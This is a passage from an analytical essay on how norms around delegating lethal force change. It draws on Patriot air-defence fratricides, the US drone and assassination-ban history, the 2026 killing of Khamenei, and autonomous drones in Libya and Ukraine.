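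Respondents' expectations about consequences could still explain part of the weapon effect. The descriptions gave no numbers, so respondents told that a nuclear strike would kill "some" people may have pictured more deaths than from a conventional strike described the same way, or thought of radiation afterwards. The experiment also covered only one hypothetical conflict between great powers, and all the respondents were American.

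Allison and colleagues did not test autonomous weapons or AI-assisted targeting, which they leave to future research. Respondents approved of cyber attacks about as much as conventional ones, so a weapon need not be familiar to be acceptable. A higher chance of success raised approval by 0.27 points for conventional weapons but by only about 0.15 for nuclear ones, so good results did less to win people over when they already disliked the weapon. These findings suggest that success in battle may do less for autonomous weapons if the public sees them as a separate and repellent category than if it sees them as ordinary weapons with better guidance. Allison and colleagues note that new military technologies may not yet have faced the sustained campaigns that helped to turn people against weapons of mass destruction.

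### One event, three explanations

The end of the American torture programme fits all three views. Robustness scholars can point out that allies and experts condemned the programme and that the United States then retreated. Bode and Huelss would expect a practice to outlast the argument about it, as this one apparently did among some of the states that had helped. Those who think acceptance follows results can cite growing doubt within the American government that the methods worked, which Lesch and colleagues mention alongside concern for human rights and the country's reputation.

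Later events did not settle the matter. Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to bring back waterboarding and worse, and Schmidt and Sikkink credit military and foreign-policy officials, including Defense Secretary James Mattis, with holding this off. This suggests that the norm against torture still influenced officials, but Trump said at the time that Mattis had told him torture was not useful, which is a reason based on results.

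The same difficulty would arise if a drone killed the wrong people and the army apologised, added a confirmation step and kept the drone in service. The apology would be evidence of a norm, and the drone's continued use would be evidence that delegation had become routine. One would also expect both from an army that simply found the drone useful. It is too easy to explain such an event afterwards, so it is better to write down beforehand what each view implies.

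### What each view predicts

| Event | If repeated use sets the standard | If the norm survives being broken | If acceptance follows results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful use | Other forces copy the small human role, with little debate | Users still feel obliged to show that people were in control | Acceptance rises, most of all among people who feel threatened |
| A disaster | Forces repair software and training but leave the division of tasks alone | Critics condemn it, and governments restore or clarify the human role | Acceptance falls, then recovers if the weapon improves or the alternatives look worse |
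| The end of the war | Permission persists in manuals, equipment and habits | Governments treat wartime use as an exception and return to the old standard | Acceptance falls with the threat, except where the weapon is still useful |
| Civilian life | Police and public agencies come to regard a smaller human role as normal | Civilian law and professional standards limit the spread | People judge each civilian use by its own results |

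The row on civilian life is the most speculative. Bode has explicitly made the prediction listed there, but the other two entries extend arguments about war to civilian life.

A disaster should provide the best evidence for telling the views apart. Success is far less informative, because an army will buy more of the weapons whether it delegates out of habit or because they work.

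## Air defence: do fatal errors pull delegation back?

Air defence has the longest record of machines that can fire without a human approving each shot, and its crews have killed friendly forces and civilians. It is the best place to see how armed forces respond to fatal errors. It is also relevant to whether allowing automatic fire at missiles has made automatic attacks on people easier to accept.

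### Speed and the automatic mode

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles, and navies had to work out how little time a crew would have against such a weapon. A missile that skims the waves stays below the ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, it arrives in

25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds,

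and at three times that speed it arrives in 28. In that time the crew must notice the missile, decide that it is hostile and hit it, and there may be several at once. Automating the work was a reasonable answer.

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot (the US Army's main ground-based air defence missile) can all be set either to require a person's approval for each shot or to fire without it.

| System | With individual approval | Automatic |
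|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The gun finds and tracks the target; an operator presses the fire button | The gun fires at whatever meets its criteria |
| Aegis | The computer recommends a shot; the crew authorises it | The ship fires at tracks that match rules the crew switched on beforehand, for example on speed, height and range |
| Patriot | An operator must authorise the shot or the system will not fire | The system fires unless an operator halts it |

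John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system. The Army built Safeguard to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost any risk of error was tolerable in such a war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many aircraft from both sides, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

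In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for operators to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Analysts later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed, but the Army was impressed and kept using the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but it persuaded nobody.

Battlefield precedents rarely change a standard so directly. The Army had an instruction against the practice, needed it in a war, and afterwards treated it as normal. The theory that use sets the standard predicts this. The view that acceptance follows results also predicts it, provided that the results that count are the ones people believe in.

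### The Tornado and the F-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

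The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have recognised an older, unencrypted reply code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and had limited information about the surrounding air traffic. The crew had followed their rules of engagement.

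Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two may be measuring different intervals. The difference matters because a minute is long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it can see. The crew had been trained to engage early, but the inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

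After this, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, locked onto a US Navy F-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

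An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight. The director gave the order that set off the attack without ever having decided to attack anything. Commanders had restored a human step without making sure that the person taking it knew what it would do.

### Eighteen per cent of what?

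Of the eleven targets that American Patriot crews fired at in that war, nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which gives the laboratory's figure of 18 per cent. Highley's complaint that critics of air defence ignore its successes does not apply here, because the eleven include the successes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, provides another denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 flights. By that measure it hardly ever made a mistake. Both figures are right. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and with so many friends in the air even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong attacks:

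2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent.

To bring that share down to 1 per cent against the same nine missiles, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights, a rate about 22 times lower. Better software could achieve part of that reduction. Clearing friendly aircraft out of the area would help just as much, and the board recommended safe return corridors.

### What the laboratory found

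Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that they mostly cannot, which supports what Bode and Watts wrote about the operator's role.

The Army had made the problem worse. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this did not reach the training courses. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system without question. They practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. It had also cut training after 1991, on the common but mistaken assumption that operators need less skill to run a more automated weapon. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers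 had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied".

This is automation bias, but Hawley puts most of the responsibility on the people who designed the system, wrote the procedures and ran the training. The crews did what the Army had taught them to do. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control".

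Hawley was hardly neutral, having predicted the trouble eleven years earlier, but the Army's own board of inquiry reached much the same view of the training. The Defense Science Board separately criticised the largely automatic operation.

### What the Army changed, and what it kept

The most drastic change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After the second shootdown, it took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. Bode and Watts describe the response to air defence accidents as tactical changes that left the main arrangement unchanged. This understates the change here, because the Air Force restored a human approval step that crews had lost, and it remained in place for more than a decade.

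The Army made its own changes, adding people to oversee firing decisions and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that identifies aircraft better. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong.

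But the system kept its automatic mode, training courses did not get much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Those failures were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

The shootdowns did reduce delegation, mainly by changing who had permission to fire. They changed the technology and the crew's daily work much less. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the Air Force to approve each shot, so the restriction practically took Patriot out of the war. This did no harm in the end, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. But permission is easy to restore, and an army under daily bombardment might have restored it within hours. The case shows that a disaster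 can reverse delegation when the threat is low, but not whether it would do so under a high threat.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending towards the ship. Some mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

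Rogers, not the automation, authorised the launch, and the computer's data gave the crew good reason to hold fire, had they trusted it. The system's design deserves a smaller share of the blame. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small screen to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts also suspect that the system had reassigned the airliner's track number to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. Hawley lists the disaster among the well-known accidents that should have warned Patriot's developers about having people supervise complex automated systems.

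On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after it took off from Tehran. The two missiles killed 176 people. By Iran's account, the unit had moved its Tor launcher without realigning it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees and made the departing airliner seem to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach the command post and fired without the required approval. Canada and Ukraine found this account seriously incomplete, and it comes from the government responsible for the deaths. If it is roughly right, human error caused the false bearing, and a person then chose to fire. Iran had also left its airspace open to airliners that night, although it expected an American attack.

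Both disasters are weak evidence about automatic firing, since a person made the decision in each, but they are better evidence about how states respond afterwards. The US Navy's investigators recommended better displays and training, and the Navy kept Aegis with its automatic mode. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over Flight 752. Neither country had an automatic decision to reverse. The Vincennes crew had correct data and used it wrongly, which can even serve as an argument for trusting machines more. Whether a disaster leads to more or less delegation depends partly on whom the investigators blame.

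### The F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. The phrase suggests missile batteries, and a rumour soon blamed a Patriot.

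The evidence points to a piloted aircraft instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who thought one or more Kuwaiti F/A-18s had probably done it and who no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a single jet that launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Ryan's summary in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) examines a video, apparently genuine but unverified, that shows the fighters close enough to see each other. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three.

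It is still unknown why the pilot fired. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid on an American camp had caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in saying so. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. Kuwait acknowledged the incident and spoke of "joint technical measures" without describing them.

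On present evidence, the F-15Es do not belong in a list of failures of automated air defence. They are more useful as a reminder that people make such mistakes with little involvement from machines. In 1994, as Newdick recalls, American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people.

Counting these incidents by cause may become harder. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that, after an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, the Pentagon announced it would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Neither term distinguishes pilot error from computer error.

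### From missiles to people

People accepted automatic missile defence under fairly special conditions. There was very little time to react, the weapon protected a ship or base within a limited area, and few civilians were likely to be there. The target was an object about to kill somebody, and nobody died if the weapon worked properly.

Only some attacks on people involve the time pressure of air defence. Soldiers facing a sudden assault may have seconds to respond, but an officer with a list of suspects usually has hours or days, so the need for speed does not justify delegating the decision. The condition of a fixed place holds for a guarded border or perimeter but not for a weapon that roams in search of targets. The absence of civilians is the condition least likely to hold, because armed groups often fight where people live. The arithmetic from Iraq matters even more there, because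 a machine that looks for a few fighters among many thousands of residents can have a very low error rate and still direct a large share of its attacks at the wrong people.

People are also harder to identify as legitimate targets than missiles are. A missile is recognisable by its speed and course, although Patriot misclassified a descending Tornado as a missile based on those signs. A person may carry a gun for several reasons, or may be wounded or trying to surrender.

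South Korea's sentry gun for its border with the North comes close to testing whether it matters in itself that the target is human. The gun guards a fixed strip that civilians may not enter, and an intruder there could open fire within seconds, so most of the conditions for delegation hold. Press reports said the gun had an automatic mode, but officials said a soldier would give the order to fire. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly exempts certain supervised defensive systems from a senior review only if they attack objects rather than people. Armed forces that automated missile defence long ago have been more cautious about automating attacks on people, at least in their public statements.

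This counts against a simple slide from automatic attacks on objects to attacks on people. But a rule that allows automatic attacks only on objects protects people only as well as the software identifies targets. Nobody in 2003 had decided that Patriot should attack aircrew automatically, but three died because the system labelled a Tornado as a missile and produced a track for a missile that was not there.

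The precedent could also spread in the way Bode and Huelss expect, if militaries copied the small human role in air defence when using weapons aimed at people. Hawley's "warm body" shows that this low standard existed in air defence, but not that anyone has applied it elsewhere.

### Evidence that would settle it

Records of firing authority in the Gulf in 2026 would be the most valuable. Iran attacked the region with large numbers of missiles and drones, the kind of pressure that had eased for Patriot crews after April 2003. If the Air Force kept control over each shot throughout, the lesson of 2003 became a lasting norm. If it handed authority back to the batteries in the first days of the war, that would point to need, while a handover in the quiet years before the war would suggest that the old routine had come back by itself. The records would also have to include each battery's operating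 mode, because a crew with permission to fire can still approve each shot by hand.

Researchers would need the requirements and manuals for newer weapons to test whether the precedent of delegating attacks on objects has influenced decisions about attacking people. A passage citing Phalanx or Patriot to justify a short human check before attacking people would be direct evidence of that influence.

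## Armed drones: can practice overturn an explicit ban?

The Army's instruction against Patriot's automatic mode was internal guidance, and one war that seemed to go well was enough to overturn it. The American ban on assassination seemed much stronger, because President Ford signed it in 1976 after a public scandal and later presidents reissued it. The ban is still in force, but a US drone campaign that began with a list of named targets has since killed thousands of people far from any conventional battlefield.

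### A ban that mostly held

The scandal came out of the Church Committee, a Senate investigation into CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. Banka and Quinn (2018) recount in *Killing Norms Softly* that the committee wanted Congress to outlaw assassination by statute. Instead, President Ford issued an executive order, which a president can change alone and without telling the public. The order, which Banka quotes in an earlier essay, forbade government employees to take part in "political assassination". Presidents Carter and Reagan dropped the word "political", and none of the three presidents defined assassination.

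The ban was vague, but it made officials hesitate. In 1984 Oliver North, a National Security Council staff member, proposed paying Lebanese teams to kill the people behind bombings of American facilities. The CIA's top lawyer thought self-defence would justify the plan, but the agency's leaders thought it would break the ban. Reagan approved it, then dropped it after a prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed eighty people. In 1998, after the bombing of two US embassies in Africa, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. A senior CIA officer later claimed to have been ready to refuse an order to kill bin Laden without trying to capture him.

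Besides principle, doubts about whether the Lebanese plan would work weighed heavily with Reagan, as Banka and Quinn point out. But the United States also held other countries to the standard. Israel was then the only state with a regular programme of targeted killing, meaning the deliberate killing, without trial, of a person whom officials have selected in advance. In July 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition" at the practice, and the American ambassador to Israel called it extrajudicial killing.

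### Quasi-secrecy, step by step

The United States adopted the same practice two months later. Banka and Quinn argue that it became normal through quasi-secrecy, in which the government keeps a programme officially secret while the public learns about it from the press and leaks. Their model has four steps.

The US government first changed the rule in secret. On 15 September 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, presented a plan to hunt and kill al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world, and President Bush gave the agency the authority. It drew up a list of about two dozen people, to which it could later add names without asking the president. Some politicians wanted to repeal the assassination ban openly, but a proposal in the House of Representatives to lift it for terrorist leaders did not pass. Government lawyers instead narrowed the ban by reasoning that killing a terrorist in self-defence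 during a war was not assassination, which one official later called "a legal fabrication to save face".

Next, reports arrive from the field and officials refuse to confirm them. On 3 November 2002 a drone strike in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda member, and five others. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, praised the strike on CNN, which infuriated Yemen's government, which had agreed to claim responsibility itself. For almost a decade afterwards, no senior US official commented on the record about a targeted killing. President Obama's first press secretary recalled being told not even to acknowledge that the drone programme existed.

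Officials then began to leak information about the secret campaign. Two journalists, David Ignatius and Jonathan Landay, found the Obama administration willing to discuss it when the story would make the administration look good. When a question became awkward, such as how far the president's power to kill extended, officials could again say the matter was classified.

Finally, the government admits what is already widely known. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, outlined a legal case for drone strikes in 2010. When John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, was asked in September 2011 whether the CIA had a drone programme, he answered with a joke. He openly confirmed it in April 2012. The government published official casualty figures in July 2016, near the end of Obama's presidency. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's final count was 563 strikes under Obama in Pakistan,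 Somalia and Yemen. Outside counts put Bush's total below fifty.

The figures drew little reaction. Banka and Quinn think people had by then heard about drone strikes for so long that they assumed someone had debated the principle years earlier. Until 2010, critics had no agreed facts to argue from, and no official would debate them.

The sequence of events is well documented, but its effect on opinion is harder to establish. No poll from before the programme exists to compare with later ones, and Americans might have approved in 2002 if Bush had asked them. There was also more debate than the model suggests. Banka and Quinn themselves cite a count of roughly 120 articles on the legal side of drone strikes in three newspapers in the year from July 2011, more than four times as many as in the year before. The CIA's torture programme also combined official denial with leaks, but never won the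 same acceptance. Banka and Quinn suggest comparing the two cases. They claim only that quasi-secrecy can work, not that it always does or that anyone planned it from the start.

The order of events counts against the view that repeated use sets the standard, because officials changed the rule first and the practice followed. Repeated use then made the new permission ordinary. Updating the list became a bureaucratic routine, and the CIA's Counterterrorism Center grew from three hundred employees to two thousand.

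### Sudden erosion or an old quarrel

Großklaus, who studies the history of targeted killing as a tool of foreign policy, disputes the idea that the norm stood firm until a shock eroded it. On this account, the rules on assassination have always drawn on both state sovereignty and liberal thought, and governments can appeal to either to reinterpret them. Sovereignty protects a foreign leader, who represents a state, but gives much less protection to a militant without one. Liberals condemn killing without trial, but they may also prefer killing one guilty person to bombing a neighbourhood. Koh made this last argument in 2010, when he said that targeting individuals spares civilians.

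The history before 2001 gives this view some support, because Bush's lawyers already had most of their reasoning ready. The self-defence argument was available for the Lebanese plan in 1984. In 1989 an Army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, wrote a memorandum that legal advisers across the government approved. Usher (2026), in *Killing Khamenei*, explains that the memorandum treated killing a foreign official in peacetime as assassination, but killing an enemy combatant during an armed conflict as lawful, even if he was asleep in his quarters.

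The attacks of September 2001 and the armed drone, however, explain the timing better than a long quarrel does. A week before the attacks, Tenet thought it would be "a terrible mistake" for the CIA to fire such a weapon. Banka thinks the war on terror would have included targeted killing even without drones, but that drones made it far more common, because earlier plots had usually failed and a drone put no American at risk.

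Birdsall (2018) argues in *Drone Warfare in Counterterrorism and Normative Change* that Bush's government claimed emergency exceptions to the law, whereas Obama's tried to change the accepted meaning of concepts such as self-defence so that the new reading would outlast the emergency. Birdsall concentrates on what officials argued in public, and Banka and Quinn on what they held back, but the two accounts are compatible. A government can reinterpret a rule in speeches while withholding the facts its critics would need to test the reinterpretation.

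### Bin Laden and the campaign for limits

American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. In *Not completely the new normal*, Jose (2017) regards this as a turning point in how other countries saw targeted killing. The United States gave much the same legal arguments as before, but the reaction was different. UN officials had repeatedly criticised targeted killings, but this time Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon expressed relief that justice had been done. Jose thinks attention shifted from the rights of the target to the safety of civilians the target might harm.

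This may be too much to infer from one death. Bin Laden was the most wanted man in the world, soldiers killed him in a raid, and the president announced it at once. Approval of that operation hardly implies approval of hundreds of unacknowledged strikes on people unknown to the public. Jose acknowledges that the acceptance may have been temporary.

Jose mainly studies Human Rights Watch, which had opposed the practice but after 2011 concentrated on limiting it. It wanted the CIA to stop carrying out strikes, the government to investigate civilian deaths, and human rights law to apply away from battlefields. In December 2013 an American strike hit a wedding procession in Yemen and may have killed up to twelve civilians. Human Rights Watch cited the strike to dispute the claim that drones spare civilians. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish casualty figures every year,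 which Jose counts as a partial success. President Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019.

The drone programme continued despite errors. Three days after Obama took office, a CIA strike in Pakistan hit the wrong target. Obama had a tense exchange with the agency about how it checked targets, but there was no serious disagreement about continuing the programme. This is roughly what one would expect if practice sets the norm, although it is also consistent with a government that thought the results justified the mistakes.

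### What the polls asked

Most Americans approved of drone strikes, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question. Banka and Quinn cite a *Washington Post* poll from February 2012 with 83 per cent support and a Gallup poll from March 2013 with 65 per cent. The *Post* asked about using drones against terrorist suspects overseas, while Gallup asked whether the government should launch drone airstrikes in other countries against suspected terrorists. In the spring of 2012, within a few months of the *Post* poll, the Pew Research Center asked about American missile strikes from pilotless aircraft against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and found 62 per cent approval, 21 points lower than the *Post*. Differences in wording and method could therefore easily account for the whole apparent fall between the *Post* and Gallup polls.

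Support also depended on who the target was. In the Gallup survey, only 41 per cent favoured strikes abroad when the suspect was a US citizen, although Banka and Quinn write that majority support held even for these strikes.

Pew's series is the most useful because it repeated the question in many countries. Approval among Americans fell from 62 per cent in 2012 to 52 per cent in 2014, then rose to 58 per cent in 2015. In 2012 more than half of respondents disapproved in 17 of the 20 countries surveyed, and in 2014 opponents outnumbered supporters in 39 of 44. At least half approved that year only in the United States, Israel, which carried out targeted killings itself, and Kenya, which was fighting a Somali militant group that American drones also attacked. Governments were no more supportive than their publics. Michael Hayden, Bush's last CIA director, said in 2012 that no government agreed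 with the American legal reasoning except Afghanistan's and perhaps Israel's.

So approval did not spread in those years to most countries that only watched the strikes. It was highest where people had reason to feel protected by them, which supports the view that acceptance depends on the strikes' results and the threat people face. Pew asked only about American strikes, so some of the opposition abroad may have been to the United States rather than to drone strikes.

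### The killing of Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 Israeli aircraft killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran, in the opening attack of the war. The United States had supplied his location. In March Israel also killed Ali Larijani, who had been negotiating indirectly with Washington. Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, argues that the American doctrine on killing foreign leaders "did not survive the day". The Parks memorandum allowed such killings only in an armed conflict, and Usher objects that this conflict began with the strike itself.

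*Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), by Duroy and Luca Trenta, is slightly more cautious. Governments that plotted against foreign leaders used to hide it or offer a legal excuse, which showed that they still recognised the norm. When Khamenei was killed, leaders celebrated openly and justified the killing by his record. Duroy and Trenta see this as the culmination of two decades in which each muted reaction made the next killing easier. After a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement that did not mention his death. Duroy and Trenta do not call the norm extinct, because many states still denounce assassination when they are the victims.

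Some lawyers object to how the debate is framed. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* argues that "assassination" is the wrong word in wartime, when the question is whether the target was a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Khamenei made military decisions, so he was arguably a lawful target, even though the attack on Iran as a whole broke the UN Charter. Margot Donzé goes further in Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026). She finds that international law has no general rule against killing state leaders and gives them special protection only when they are abroad. Duroy and Trenta replied that they had meant a norm in the political scientists' sense, not a legal rule, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

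The drone campaign only partly explains Khamenei's death. In 1990 the US Air Force's chief of staff lost his job for suggesting Saddam Hussein should be the focus of an air campaign. In 2003 the United States brought forward its invasion of Iraq because it thought it had found him. By then it had carried out just one drone strike outside a conventional battlefield, so the reluctance to target a head of state in war had already weakened for other reasons.

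American officials now discuss such killings quite freely. Trump said in July that he might kill a third "level" of Iranian leaders (Nerozzi 2026, *Trump contemplates assassinating more Iranian leaders, warns he 'may be gone too'*). In November officials were again considering assassinations, and opponents warned that Iran might retaliate against Americans, according to an NBC report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran*. That objection is about consequences, but officials who think a killing is wrong may find it more persuasive to argue that it is risky.

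The written ban failed to stop any of this largely because presidents controlled what it meant. No outside body could reject their reading, as the Committee against Torture had done on torture. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn told Washington Monthly (2026) that a president can override the ban at any time. Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026), by Trenta and Arturo Jimenez-Bacardi, calls for the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to investigate the operation, as Common Dreams notes. If Congress put the ban into a statute, as the Church Committee wanted, that would be good evidence that the norm had survived.

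### How far the analogy goes

People, not machines, chose the targets of drone strikes and fired the weapons. Under Obama, more than a hundred officials took part in vetting names. Public approval of these strikes is therefore almost no evidence of whether people would let software make the choice. The precedent is more informative about norms on killing from a distance, attacking unnamed people, and secrecy.

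Drones made killing politically easier because their operators were far away. American casualties often force a government to explain a secret operation, and drones removed the risk of such casualties. Autonomous weapons would share this advantage, so governments could probably use them for a long time before voters demanded an explanation.

Many of the strikes targeted people whose names the CIA did not know. Officials approved these "signature" strikes because of how the people behaved. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, objected that neither associating with militants nor carrying a gun in a place where most men do makes someone a fighter. The law requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. Signature strikes matter for AI because targeting software also searches data for patterns of behaviour. They showed that a government would kill on such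 evidence when people interpreted it. It is unclear whether the public accepted this, because the polls asked about suspected terrorists and extremists, and outside researchers could seldom tell signature strikes from attacks on named people.

Quasi-secrecy may work differently with AI. Americans could get used to drone strikes because reporters could find the wreckage and count the dead, even while officials said nothing. But wreckage does not show who or what picked the target, so armed forces could get used to delegating that choice to AI while the public sees only another air strike and forms no view of the delegation.

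## Ukraine: does wartime need create a lasting permission?

In Ukraine, investigators have begun to find small computers in the wreckage of drones, and sometimes they can work out from the software what a drone was looking for. The war has therefore produced more evidence about machine targeting than the American drone campaign did, although most of it comes from one side. Ukraine also has an unusually strong reason to delegate, because it is fighting for its survival against a larger army. An army that adopts a practice to survive may give it up when the danger passes, or it may keep it, as the US Army kept Patriot's automatic mode after the Gulf War.

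### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

Weapons that search for their own targets predate the current wave of AI. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack. Bode, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, classes it as an autonomous weapon, and counts at least 15 armed forces that have loitering munitions of some kind. The Harpy is much like missile defence in that it attacks objects identifiable by a distinctive signal.

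The Kargu-2 caused more alarm because its reported targets were people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. The "or" leaves unclear which weapons did this, and the panel's main text gives no source for how the autonomous weapons were programmed. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone.

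The drone's manufacturer, STM, had advertised deep-learning algorithms and an autonomous mode, and one Turkish defence site had mentioned facial recognition. STM's later denial suggests that in 2021 a company still expected trouble from being linked to a machine that killed people without a human deciding to. But the panel was also investigating breaches of an arms embargo, which gave STM another reason for the denial.

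### Why jamming moves the decision into the drone

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. This takes a radio link, and the defender tries to drown it out with a jammer. The jammer usually stands close to whatever it protects, so it is most effective just when the pilot most needs the link. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and an equally powerful jammer stands beside it. When the drone has 500 metres left to fly, the jamming reaches it

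(9,500 ÷ 500)² = 361 times

as strongly as the pilot's commands do. Real radios have ways of resisting this, but hills and buildings make matters worse by blocking the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

An army can respond to jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snag. It can also have the pilot choose a target from a distance and let the drone fly the last stretch alone. In both cases a person still selects the target. Jamming is therefore a good explanation for why armies use drones that home in by themselves, but it doesn't explain well why they would use drones that search for their own targets.

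Distance better explains the drones that search for targets. To hit moving targets far behind the front with a pilot in control, an army needs a satellite network such as Starlink or a long chain of relays. Without either, it can attack only fixed places whose coordinates it already knows. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, argues that this is why Russia is working towards drones that find their own targets.

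### How far each side had gone by late 2026

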